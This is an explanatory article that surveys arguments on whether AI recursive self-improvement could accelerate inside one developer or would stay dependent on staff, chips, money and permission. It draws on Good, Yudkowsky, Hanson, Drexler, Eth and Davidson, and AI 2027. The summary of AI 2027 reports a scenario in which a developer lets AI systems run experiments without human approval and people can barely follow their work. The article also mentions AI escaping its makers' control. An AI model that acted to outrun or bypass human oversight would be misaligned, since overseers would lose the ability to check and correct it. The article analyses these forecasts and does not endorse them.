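# Whether recursive self-improvement in AI would be self-contained or depend on organisations

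## What recursive self-improvement means and what an AI developer needs from outside

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems build more capable AI systems, which then build systems more capable still. In the strong sense of the term, AI systems do all of this work without human researchers. No company has achieved this. In 2026, AI tools write a growing share of the code at the leading developers, but people still set the goals and direct the research.

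Some researchers expect recursive self-improvement to be a self-contained loop, which would keep accelerating inside a single developer with no human researchers and no growth in chips, data or money from outside. Others expect an organisationally dependent loop, which would accelerate only while people, firms, markets or governments supply something that the AI systems cannot produce themselves.

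### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's term

The argument goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) begins a critique of current forecasts with this passage, then asks what the improving "self" is.

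Three years before that paper, Good (1962) sketched the mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, or somewhat more. They would teach it, among other things, how it was built, and then have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. By an "explosive" development Good meant progress far faster than any science had seen before, not growth without end. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, though he allowed that it might. An editor of the volume added that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields because they draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. Good guessed at the cost of his machine but did not say who would manufacture the larger one it designed.

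The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it and plausibly with coining it. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) took up the idea of a "seed AI", a starting system that can modify its own architecture. People have used tools to make better tools for thousands of years while their brains have stayed much the same, whereas a seed AI would also redesign the system that does the inventing. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) similarly distinguished software that only improves from software that also improves its ability to improve.

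*Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues from this difference that a process good at developing other processes should either stall or shoot upwards when turned on itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely. Both Good and Yudkowsky thus inferred a sharp acceleration directly from the idea of machines that design machines. Economists have since treated that inference as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

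### Five meanings of the phrase

Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" and related terms to mean at least five things. The table uses Cunningham and colleagues' definitions where they give them.

| Meaning | What has to be true | Human researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A technology's output today helps to improve it tomorrow | Usually present | Any |
| Recursive self-improvement, weak sense | AI tools speed up AI development that people still direct | Present and in charge | Faster than without the tools |
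| Recursive self-improvement, strong sense | AI systems do the whole work of building more capable successors, which then do the same | None | Any |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute | Possibly present, in constant number | Rising |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Possibly present | Rising without limit |

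The feedback loop is the broadest of these and covers almost any technology, such as a hammer that a smith uses to forge a better hammer. In everyday usage in 2026, people often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean little more than the weak sense. Willison (2026), a software developer, explains the abbreviation RSI on his weblog as AI systems that help train their successors, and notes that OpenAI used the abbreviation alone in an account of how coding agents help its research team. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use the strong sense, in which a technology has fully automated its own improvement.

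Many authors also use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean any rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability that AI's own research drives, with no mention of infinity. A software intelligence explosion is such a rise that comes from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues add one more term, "R&D automatability". AI research is automatable when AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. A system that equals a good research team at ten times the price does not qualify. Research can be automatable without being automated, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs.

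### Why full automation does not guarantee acceleration

The strong sense describes who does the work, while self-sustaining acceleration describes how the pace changes. Either can occur without the other. A laboratory with a constant staff of a thousand researchers and steadily improving AI tools might speed up every year, yet still collapse if they all resigned. Even a laboratory with no human researchers might slow down.

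Cunningham and colleagues describe a core feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms faster. They measure the algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute (the computation used to train a model meant for use) needed for a given capability halves. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its basic prediction task by a factor of 700.

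Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the easy ideas run out, so that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. The first doubling takes 12 months. What happens next depends on how much each doubling adds to the research effort that the AI systems can bring to bear. These numbers are invented for illustration:

- If each doubling raises that effort by half, the next doublings take 16 months and then about 21. The laboratory has no human researchers, and it is slowing down.
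- If each doubling also doubles the effort, every further doubling takes 12 months. This is exponential growth at a constant rate, so nothing accelerates.
- If each doubling triples the effort, the next doublings take 8 months and then a little over 5. The intervals shrink so fast that their sum never passes 36 months, however many of them one adds up. On paper, efficiency reaches infinity within three years.

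Full automation holds in all three cases, but only the last one accelerates. The last case also shows what "infinity in finite time" means, though no real system would get there because the ratio would stop being constant first. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about their own model, noting that the strength of the feedback can change as the process goes on, so an acceleration that sustains itself today may prove temporary.

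Automation can disappoint because of bottlenecks as well as diminishing returns. If AI systems produce good ideas a hundred times faster but each idea needs a trial on scarce chips, the supply of chips limits the rate of progress. Economists know both patterns from older technologies. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, describes two opposing effects on growth in each economic era. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more new ones, which speeds it up. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he assumed that the second effect would be stronger. It may be, but the machine's design ability does not guarantee it.

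### Elasticity and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Two tools recur in the debate about which force is stronger. One is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. For an output Y and an input X, it is d log Y / d log X. If one percent more researchers yield half a percent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies discoveries by the square root of two, or about 1.4.

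Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent increase in capability makes AI find improvements 0.4 percent faster. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms then speeds up the search by 0.2 percent (0.5 × 0.4). The condition for self-sustaining acceleration combines such elasticities around the whole loop.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures each model's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A combined score helps because any single benchmark can't distinguish strong models once they all score near the maximum. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 on the index, and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

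For their calculations, the economists define capability as the exponential of the index score, so one extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. This factor follows from their choice of definition and does not mean that Opus 4.8 is 2.7 times as useful as its predecessor. The index also averages over skills, so a model could gain on it while remaining weak at some part of research that matters for the loop.

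### How a developer makes a frontier model

Work on a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, starts with researchers proposing changes to the neural network's design, the training method or the data. Most proposals fail, so the developer tests them first, usually at a much smaller scale than the final model. These experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the other 90 percent went to training that did not directly shape a public product.

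Meanwhile, other staff collect and filter text, code and image data. They also buy or build more specialised data: worked examples from experts, and practice environments in which a model attempts a task and receives a score.

The training run then begins with pretraining, in which the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Salvaggio describes one method behind recent gains in coding and mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces an answer, a program checks whether it is right, and further training makes the model more likely to produce text like its correct answers. The method suits problems with checkable answers, and Salvaggio doubts that progress on such problems carries over to the rest of research.

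Before release, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test the finished model for abilities and dangers. After release, the developer runs the model for customers, which takes more computation, known as inference compute. The same chips could run AI researchers inside the company, so serving customers leaves less computation for research.

Much of what goes into these steps comes from other organisations. Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures in the table from earlier work.

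| Input | Who supplies it | Size or growth |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | The labour market, universities, rival firms | Staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025; researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models |
| Chips | Chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies | Total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year |
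| Electricity and sites | Power companies, landowners, local authorities | Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 |
| Data | The public web, users, vendors such as Surge AI and Scale AI | Few public estimates of spending exist |
| Money | Investors and customers | Revenue grows about threefold a year, but outside investment pays for most spending |
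| Permission | Legislatures, regulators, courts | No single measure |

Even a large developer buys from several suppliers. Willison quotes Anthropic's presentation to investors, in which co-founder Tom Brown describes training and running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from NVIDIA and AMD. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026 and, according to Salvaggio, aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

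Money links the other rows, because more capable AI earns more, and the earnings (or the promise of them) buy more compute and data, which make the next AI more capable. This economic feedback loop has run alongside the core feedback loop for the whole history of the industry. Algorithms improved quickly while staff, chips and budgets all multiplied, so the trend alone doesn't show how quickly algorithms would have improved if those inputs had stayed constant.

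### Three kinds of dependence

A loop of self-improvement could depend on others for its labour, for a growing supply of material inputs, or for permission and finance. In practice, it can depend on others for some of these and not the rest.

A developer depends on human labour if some part of its research would stop or slow without people. For example, a developer might have spare chips and AI systems that write all the code and run all the experiments but choose poorly among research directions. Its progress would then depend on the few people who choose well, and extra chips would not replace them.

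A developer depends on growing material inputs if each step up in capability needs more chips, power or data than the last. This could be true even of a developer with no human researchers, if its new algorithms improved results only in larger training runs. The loop would then accelerate no faster than suppliers could build factories and power stations. The developer would depend on those suppliers whether people or robots staffed the factories, so long as somebody else controlled the output.

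If a developer depends on permission or finance, other parties can decide to stop the self-improvement loop, even if the developer has automated its research and has all the chips it will ever need. A lender can refuse to extend a loan, a regulator can forbid a training run, and a court can freeze a company's assets. Money is close to being a material input, since developers mostly want it to buy chips and power. But investors also have their own reasons for their decisions, and they may withdraw while hardware is still plentiful.

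By definition, a self-contained loop works without human researchers and doesn't need growing inputs from outside. It can still depend on permission and on a constant supply of outside inputs, which can be enormous. The developer starts with chips that other firms designed and manufactured, in buildings that other firms put up. It also needs a continuous supply of electricity from a power company. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses about 876 gigawatt-hours in a year. Chips fail and need replacement, and cooling systems need repair. A self-contained loop could keep accelerating after deliveries of additional chips ended, but it would stop if it lost its electricity supply.

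## The case that the loop would sustain itself inside one developer

### An AI that reinvests its intelligence

The earliest arguments for a self-contained loop concerned a machine that understands its own design well enough to improve it, and had little to do with companies or chips. Ordinary programs gain little from working on themselves. An optimising compiler, for example, makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on its own code. The compiler then finishes sooner but finds the same optimisations as before, so running it on itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a program able to redesign its own thinking would not have this limit, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one.

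Yudkowsky expected most of the gain to come from hardware the system already had. *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) describes a cascade of improvements that carries an AI's abilities close to the limits of its current hardware. The developer would need new chips only to go beyond that point. Hanson disputed this at length in the exchange that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

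Human economies also improve themselves, but this has not led to explosive growth. Yudkowsky suspected that they would grow faster if governments and bureaucracies did not interfere whenever times were good. He thought this interference came from human stupidity and conflicting incentives, so an AI would not face it. On this view, organisations mostly slow improvement down. He conceded that an AI without insight into its own code would find it hard to rewrite, and that human programmers would probably do most of the work until it gained that insight. Today's language models are largely in that position, because their abilities lie in billions of numerical weights that researchers can only partly interpret. A model can't simply read its own design and correct it.

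In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, note that he drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and that he expected an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds". The duration affects whether the loop would depend on other organisations, because a loop lasting years might need several deliveries of chips, while one lasting seconds would finish before any could arrive.

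In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a crossover point after which most of the effort that improves an AI system comes from the system itself rather than from people. Every gain in ability then also adds to the effort behind the next gain. According to Davidson and Houlden, Bostrom was uncertain how long the step from human-level to superintelligent AI would take, but found days or weeks plausible. The crossover alone does not guarantee such speed, but after it a developer could lose its human researchers and still keep most of its research effort.

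### How software alone could sustain the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading developer. These systems would improve AI as people do now, by proposing changes, testing them and interpreting the results, so the modern argument does not require a model to understand its own weights. The paper assumes that the number of chips stops growing when these systems arrive, so all later progress has to come from software. Software here means everything apart from the chips: network designs, training methods, data, and the tools and prompts around a finished model.

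The process begins with chips the developer already has. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

The number of copies a developer can run rises as it trains larger models. Under a common rule for training language models, a developer with 100 times as much computing power should make the model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much data. Each copy then needs 10 times as much computing power to run, so the developer can run 10 times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. They estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do any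 kind of AI software research, and most of those people do not work on the most advanced systems.

However, each copy may do much less research than a person. The first systems able to do all of the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do as much as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson think this stage would be short, because the cost of running a given model falls quickly.

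Next, the AI researchers find better algorithms. The developer can use these to run the same model more cheaply, as OpenAI mostly did when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and so run more copies. It can also use them to train a more capable model with the same computation, which makes each copy a better researcher. Either way, the same chips now do more research, which leads to further improvements.

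An ordinary laboratory that wants twice as many researchers has to find, hire and train them. An automated laboratory can double its researchers as soon as it installs an algorithm that halves the computing power needed to run the model. The new copies start with all the knowledge of the old ones. They can work around the clock, and if a copy pursues a mistaken approach, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version of it. The developer needs no new customers, because it uses the models itself, and no new factory, because the chips are already running.

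At the time, Eth and Davidson thought the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. They guessed that the larger research staff might shorten this to a month or two. For the doublings to keep getting faster, each has to take less than twice as much research as the one before. They judged from the history of image recognition and several other fields that software had probably met this condition, but the supply of chips was also growing in those years. They were much less sure that software would still meet it if the supply of chips stayed constant.

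### Experiments and training time

AI research depends heavily on experiments, and adding researchers without adding chips leaves each one with less computing power to run them. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI systems doing research could use their plentiful thinking time to find errors before an experiment starts, and could stop it once the result is clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs little computation, such as improving prompts and tools.

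Human researchers already do all of these things to some extent, but no laboratory has had to rely on them while its staff grew a thousandfold and its supply of chips stayed the same. Eth and Davidson also concede that past researchers may have picked the easiest discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and a laboratory with constant hardware would not reach new scales. They add that as models become more capable, experiments on small models may reveal less about them.

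Training is the other delay. A new frontier model can take months to train, and if every generation took that long, the loop could repeat only a few times a year. The proposed solution is to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, the developer can make the next run three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a stronger model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, the total training time stays under eight months, however many runs there are. If each takes nine tenths as long, the limit is 20 months.

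*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the time for one trip around the loop, the generation time, separately from capability. In these models, capability can go to infinity in finite time only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If some step can't get any shorter, such as a training run or a safety review, progress may still be very fast, but capability can't become infinite in finite time. The case for a self-contained loop still holds, because it only requires progress to accelerate over a useful range. But progress would probably stop accelerating once the developer could no longer shorten the cycle.

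Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that the number of chips stays constant and no social factor intervenes. They gave the figure reluctantly, in a footnote, because they did not want readers to give it too much weight. They add that even if the loop slowed down and no explosion occurred, AI might still advance at about its recent overall pace for a year or so without additional hardware.

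Davidson and Houlden later estimated how large the explosion would be. In their model, the developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Because the supply of chips for experiments stays constant, they expect software progress to speed up only about eightfold at first. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, into less than one year. They put the chance that it would compress more than ten years at about 20 percent.

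They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. It assumes that the developer never pauses so that people can understand what the systems have built, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. The estimates therefore address only whether progress needs a growing supply of chips, not whether a real company would run its laboratory without such pauses.

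### Why a developer might remove people from the loop

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for a company to automate its own AI research. In this scenario, a fictional American developer called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. It trains its models to be especially good at AI research, because the more of its own work it automates, the faster it moves. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they say that much of it is guesswork.

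OpenBrain therefore uses its best models internally before it sells them. In January 2027 it is still training Agent-2, which it updates every day, and it decides not to release the model yet. Its stated reason is that the model is dangerous, but it also prefers to focus on research. Further training is still improving the model, and preparing a product for release takes months. Only about 200 employees and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do. Customers' only contribution to this stage is the money they have already paid.

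In the AI 2027 scenario, secrecy becomes more valuable as the models improve. A rival that stole Agent-1, the previous model, could have raised its research speed by nearly 50 percent. After Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the US government tightens security, and some employees lose their access or their jobs because they lack a clearance. Losing them does little harm to OpenBrain's work because so much of the research is automated. A laboratory in this position talks to fewer outsiders and depends less on each employee.

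The remaining people also become slow compared with the AI systems. By April 2027, checking one day of an AI system's work takes people several days. In June, researchers suggest ideas and learn that the AI systems tested and rejected them three weeks earlier, and some managers do harm by supervising too closely. In September, the models think about 50 times as fast as a person. If a manager took one day to approve an experiment, the AI systems waiting would lose the equivalent of 50 days of thinking. A company in a race would have a strong reason to let them run experiments without approval.

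This explains why a developer would want to remove people, but it does not show that research can go on without them. Kokotajlo and colleagues simply assume that the models learn good research judgement during 2027. They are more cautious about how much AI labour alone can achieve, as their figures for each model show.

| Date in the scenario | Model | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with no AI help | Main limit at this stage |
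|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Poor at long tasks, needs careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Chooses research directions no better than a below-average OpenBrain scientist |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Diminishing returns to coding, weak research judgement |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 times | Shortage of chips for experiments |

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional developer called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast. *AI 2027* attributes about half of past AI progress to greater computing power, so the overall pace only doubles. Even Agent-4, a better researcher than any person, is often short of chips.

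OpenBrain also receives a great deal from outside. By late 2025 it has spent $100 billion on data centres that draw two gigawatts, and it plans to at least double them during 2026. It pays people about $4 billion a year to record themselves doing long tasks, and uses the recordings as training data. It keeps the White House informed because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it. In August 2027, officials prepare a plan to take rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. By September human researchers can barely follow the work, so the scenario comes close to recursive self-improvement in the strong sense. But the loop has never had to run on a fixed supply of chips or without the government's permission.

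### Maintaining chips and expanding their number

A developer needs far less from other companies to keep its existing hardware running than to expand it, so its dependence on them for chips and electricity counts less against a self-contained loop than it seems to.

A developer needs far fewer new chips to maintain its computing capacity than to expand it at the current global rate. Suppose it owns a million chips and a tenth of them fail each year. It would need 100,000 new chips a year to maintain its capacity. To grow as fast as the world's total AI computing capacity, which increases about 3.3-fold a year, it would need the equivalent of 2.4 million of its current chips in the first year and 7.9 million in the second. Its electricity use would stay the same if it only replaced failed chips and more than triple each year if it grew at the global rate, unless newer chips used less power.

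A supplier that refused new orders would therefore have little immediate influence over a developer with a working software loop. The developer could store spare parts in advance or switch off a few machines. If the intelligence explosion took less than a year, as Davidson and Houlden think likely, most of the chips would outlast it. Eth and Davidson's calculation leaves out growth in hardware. They expect hardware to keep growing, which they think makes an explosion more likely than the calculation suggests.

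The answer is weaker if the explosion takes several years, because the company would have to keep replacing equipment and paying bills while it may be earning little from models it keeps to itself. It also fails if research needs ever larger experiments, because a fixed stock of chips would then limit progress no matter how many ideas the developer had. Even if the answer holds, the developer would still depend on permission.

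### How the forecasts have changed

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 with dates that its own team already considered early. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other team members, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of the possibilities. Davidson and Houlden used a different method and compared only the speed after full automation. They put the probability of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027* at roughly 20 percent.

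The team's 2026 forecasts concern a narrower milestone, the automated coder. A developer reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone doesn't cover choosing research directions, so the forecasts bear more on when the loop could begin than on whether it would need outsiders. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it up to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount.

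They had several reasons for the change. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* switched to a newer version of this measure and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland also now thought that task length doubled faster than every 5.5 months, their previous assumption. Their next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, appeared in August with slightly earlier dates again. They were somewhat more confident in these dates because they had improved their model and gathered more evidence.

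## The case that the loop would remain part of an organisation and an economy

Most people who doubt that the loop would be self-contained still expect AI to speed up AI research, and many think it already has. They have three separate reasons for doubt. Some think the system that improves is an organisation or a whole economy, and the model is only part of it. Others think part of each gain is lost before it can contribute to the next. Others think AI becomes more capable mainly through use across the economy, so a laboratory working alone would miss much of what it needs.

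### Hanson's objection to a local explosion

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the first idea on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Hanson wrote a further post in 2014. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local increase in capability, which he nicknamed "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, in which "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would become far more intelligent than anything else around, and would soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

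Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's description of the scenario he disputes, in which a small team with resources tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in its AI system's architecture. The team and its system then quickly pull ahead of everyone else.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that intelligence comes from having many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. Living organisms and industries improve through a great many small changes, although academic fields often reduce their subjects to simple essences. If AI is similar, no single discovery will put a team far ahead, and the best system will contain improvements from many firms, which buy, license and copy one another's work. A firm that stopped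 exchanging work with the others would have to reinvent most of what they know.

During the debate, Hanson made the point with an imaginary start-up called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the tools to itself until they are far better than anyone else's, and then take over one industry after another. Hanson asked why investors should believe this, and compared UberTool with Douglas Engelbart's real laboratory. Engelbart's team built the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, and used its own tools to build better ones. The tools eventually changed office work everywhere, but the laboratory did not take over the economy.

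Yudkowsky replied in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that a mouse helps a programmer only a little and doesn't change the programmer's brain, which does most of the work of inventing the next tool. He made a similar point about Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips. Suppose they need two years to double the speed of a chip. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those chips, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months, provided each doubling required the same amount of engineering work. Intel's human engineers think no faster when the chips improve, so they need another two years.

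The two also disagreed about human evolution. Yudkowsky thought the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to people showed how much a fairly small change to a brain can achieve. According to AI Impacts, Hanson thinks the research on human uniqueness traces language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in architecture. People then accumulated knowledge over many generations by sharing it, which is closer to his picture of an economy.

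The AI industry has so far developed partly as Hanson expected and partly as Yudkowsky did. Frontier models come from companies that employ thousands of people and buy from many suppliers, which fits Hanson's view much better than the idea of a small team with tiny resources. However, trade has not spread the lead evenly. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, sees two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly. Yudkowsky's argument also starts only when AI systems can redesign the thing that does the research, so the record of an industry run by human researchers cannot refute it.

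### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned another part of Yudkowsky's picture. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from research and development as companies practise it. Developers automate one task after another: finding data, proposing a design, training a model, testing the result. Each task becomes a service with a limited job, and some services help to build new ones. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a set of services that together could do any task people want done, including AI research.

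In Drexler's model, AI technology as a whole improves itself without any individual AI system doing so. A service that designs networks needs no information about its own design and no goals of its own. People can choose the goals and inspect the steps between services while machines do most of the work. The model therefore counts against the scenario in which a single agent rewrites itself and escapes its makers' control.

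Drexler's argument is much weaker against a self-contained loop than against a single self-improving agent. One company could own all the services and run them on its own chips, and Drexler expected progress to become very fast as people did less of the work. Eth and Davidson's argument in the previous section doesn't depend on a single agent, only on enough research labour from some source.

### Organisations that already improve themselves

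Sebastian Benthall (2012) argues in the LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* that recursive self-improvement is already familiar in organisations. Benthall defines an organisation as a group of people who coordinate, together with the information technology they use. In Benthall's view, many organisations pursue their goals much better than any individual could. They also work on becoming more intelligent, because they can raise money, buy computing power and pay for AI research. Benthall concludes that superhuman intelligences already exist and compete with one another, so an artificial one would have rivals from the start.

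When other forum members objected that these improvements are not recursive, Benthall gave the example of a software company that maintains its own issue tracker, a program for recording faults and assigning work to developers. A better tracker helps the developers improve all the company's software, including the tracker. Another member pointed to Eclipse, a programming tool that its developers use to write Eclipse itself.

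The members who disagreed accepted that such loops exist but thought they were too weak to produce an explosion. One of them compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of the same size. The total that follows from one improvement is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is below 1, this sum approaches 1/(1 − *k*):

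- With *k* = 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself.
- With *k* = 0.9, it leads to a total of ten.
- With *k* = 1.1, the total has no limit, and the fiftieth round of consequences alone contains more than 100 improvements.

The member guessed that *k* is much less than 1 for companies, because their people change so slowly. Training two people to understand a program takes a company about twice as much time as training one, whereas it can copy software instantly. People also communicate slowly. Another member estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits per second, while the optic nerve carries about 10 million. Someone else added that if an organisation could easily become far more powerful, an ambitious one would already have done so.

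Nobody in the exchange measured *k*. A supporter of Benthall's position replied that the whole economy has grown exponentially for a long time. It has, but its population and capital have also grown, so its growth does not show what a loop would do without additional inputs. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback in AI research in 2026 would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

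Benthall also replied that organisations consist of computers as well as people, so the limits of the human brain do not apply to all of their thinking, and they can move more of it to machines. He expected a growing AI to have coordination problems like those of a growing company. But if companies can escape human limits by replacing people with machines, the history of companies run by people is a poor guide to how fast those machines would improve.

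### The "self" in self-improvement

In November 2026, after language models had taken over much of the coding, Salvaggio raised the related question of where the boundary of the improving "self" lies. He compared a fully enclosed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which amplifies whatever it picks up until only noise remains. A developer's AI agents are usually copies of one trained model, so they tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. To keep improving, they would need a source of variety.

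Self-improving systems would also need a way to tell improvements from mistakes. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen et al., 2026), a survey of the technical literature quoted by Salvaggio, every self-improvement loop assumes that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". A test program can supply that signal for code, but no equally reliable test exists for whether a research question is worth a year's work. When people make that decision, they are part of the system that is improving.

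*Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, applies the same idea to a report that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks. The author suspects that human researchers often specify those tasks, following objectives that managers and executives have chosen. The author sees ample evidence of recursive self-improvement in the weak sense and almost none in the strong sense.

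This describes how laboratories worked in 2026 but does not show that the missing judgement has to come from people. A developer could train several models on different data to vary their ideas, and experiments provide feedback that no person has to supply. Salvaggio himself says that adding diversity is not impossible, though he thinks it is a very different task from having many copies of one model work on problems that a program can mark.

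### A firm with only AI staff

To replace all its staff with AI, a developer would need systems that could do many different jobs. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists theorists, coders, engineers who scale up small models, staff who look for new training data, and safety teams. It suggests that AI may take some time to learn to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. It also warns against confident guesses about which jobs are safe from automation, since algorithm design seemed safe until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began to do it.

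A firm that had automated all these jobs would still be an organisation, with budgets, departments, managers and disputes about which experiment should get the chips. Benthall's description would fit it as well as it fits a firm with human employees. But if this firm kept accelerating on the chips it had, with no growth in outside inputs, its loop would be self-contained.

Depending on an organisation is different from depending on people. Coordination problems may slow down any large group of workers, and these problems might remain even if AI systems replaced the people. But a developer that relies on the taste of a few excellent researchers depends on people only until an AI system can match that taste.

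An AI firm might coordinate better than a human one. In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that such a firm could copy its best workers along with everything they know. Participants in the discussion of Benthall's post had considered this years earlier. One thought that the owner could give all the workers the same goals, and so avoid much of what human firms spend on supervision. Another thought that copies would soon diverge as their experiences differed, and would be only slightly easier to coordinate than thousands of strangers.

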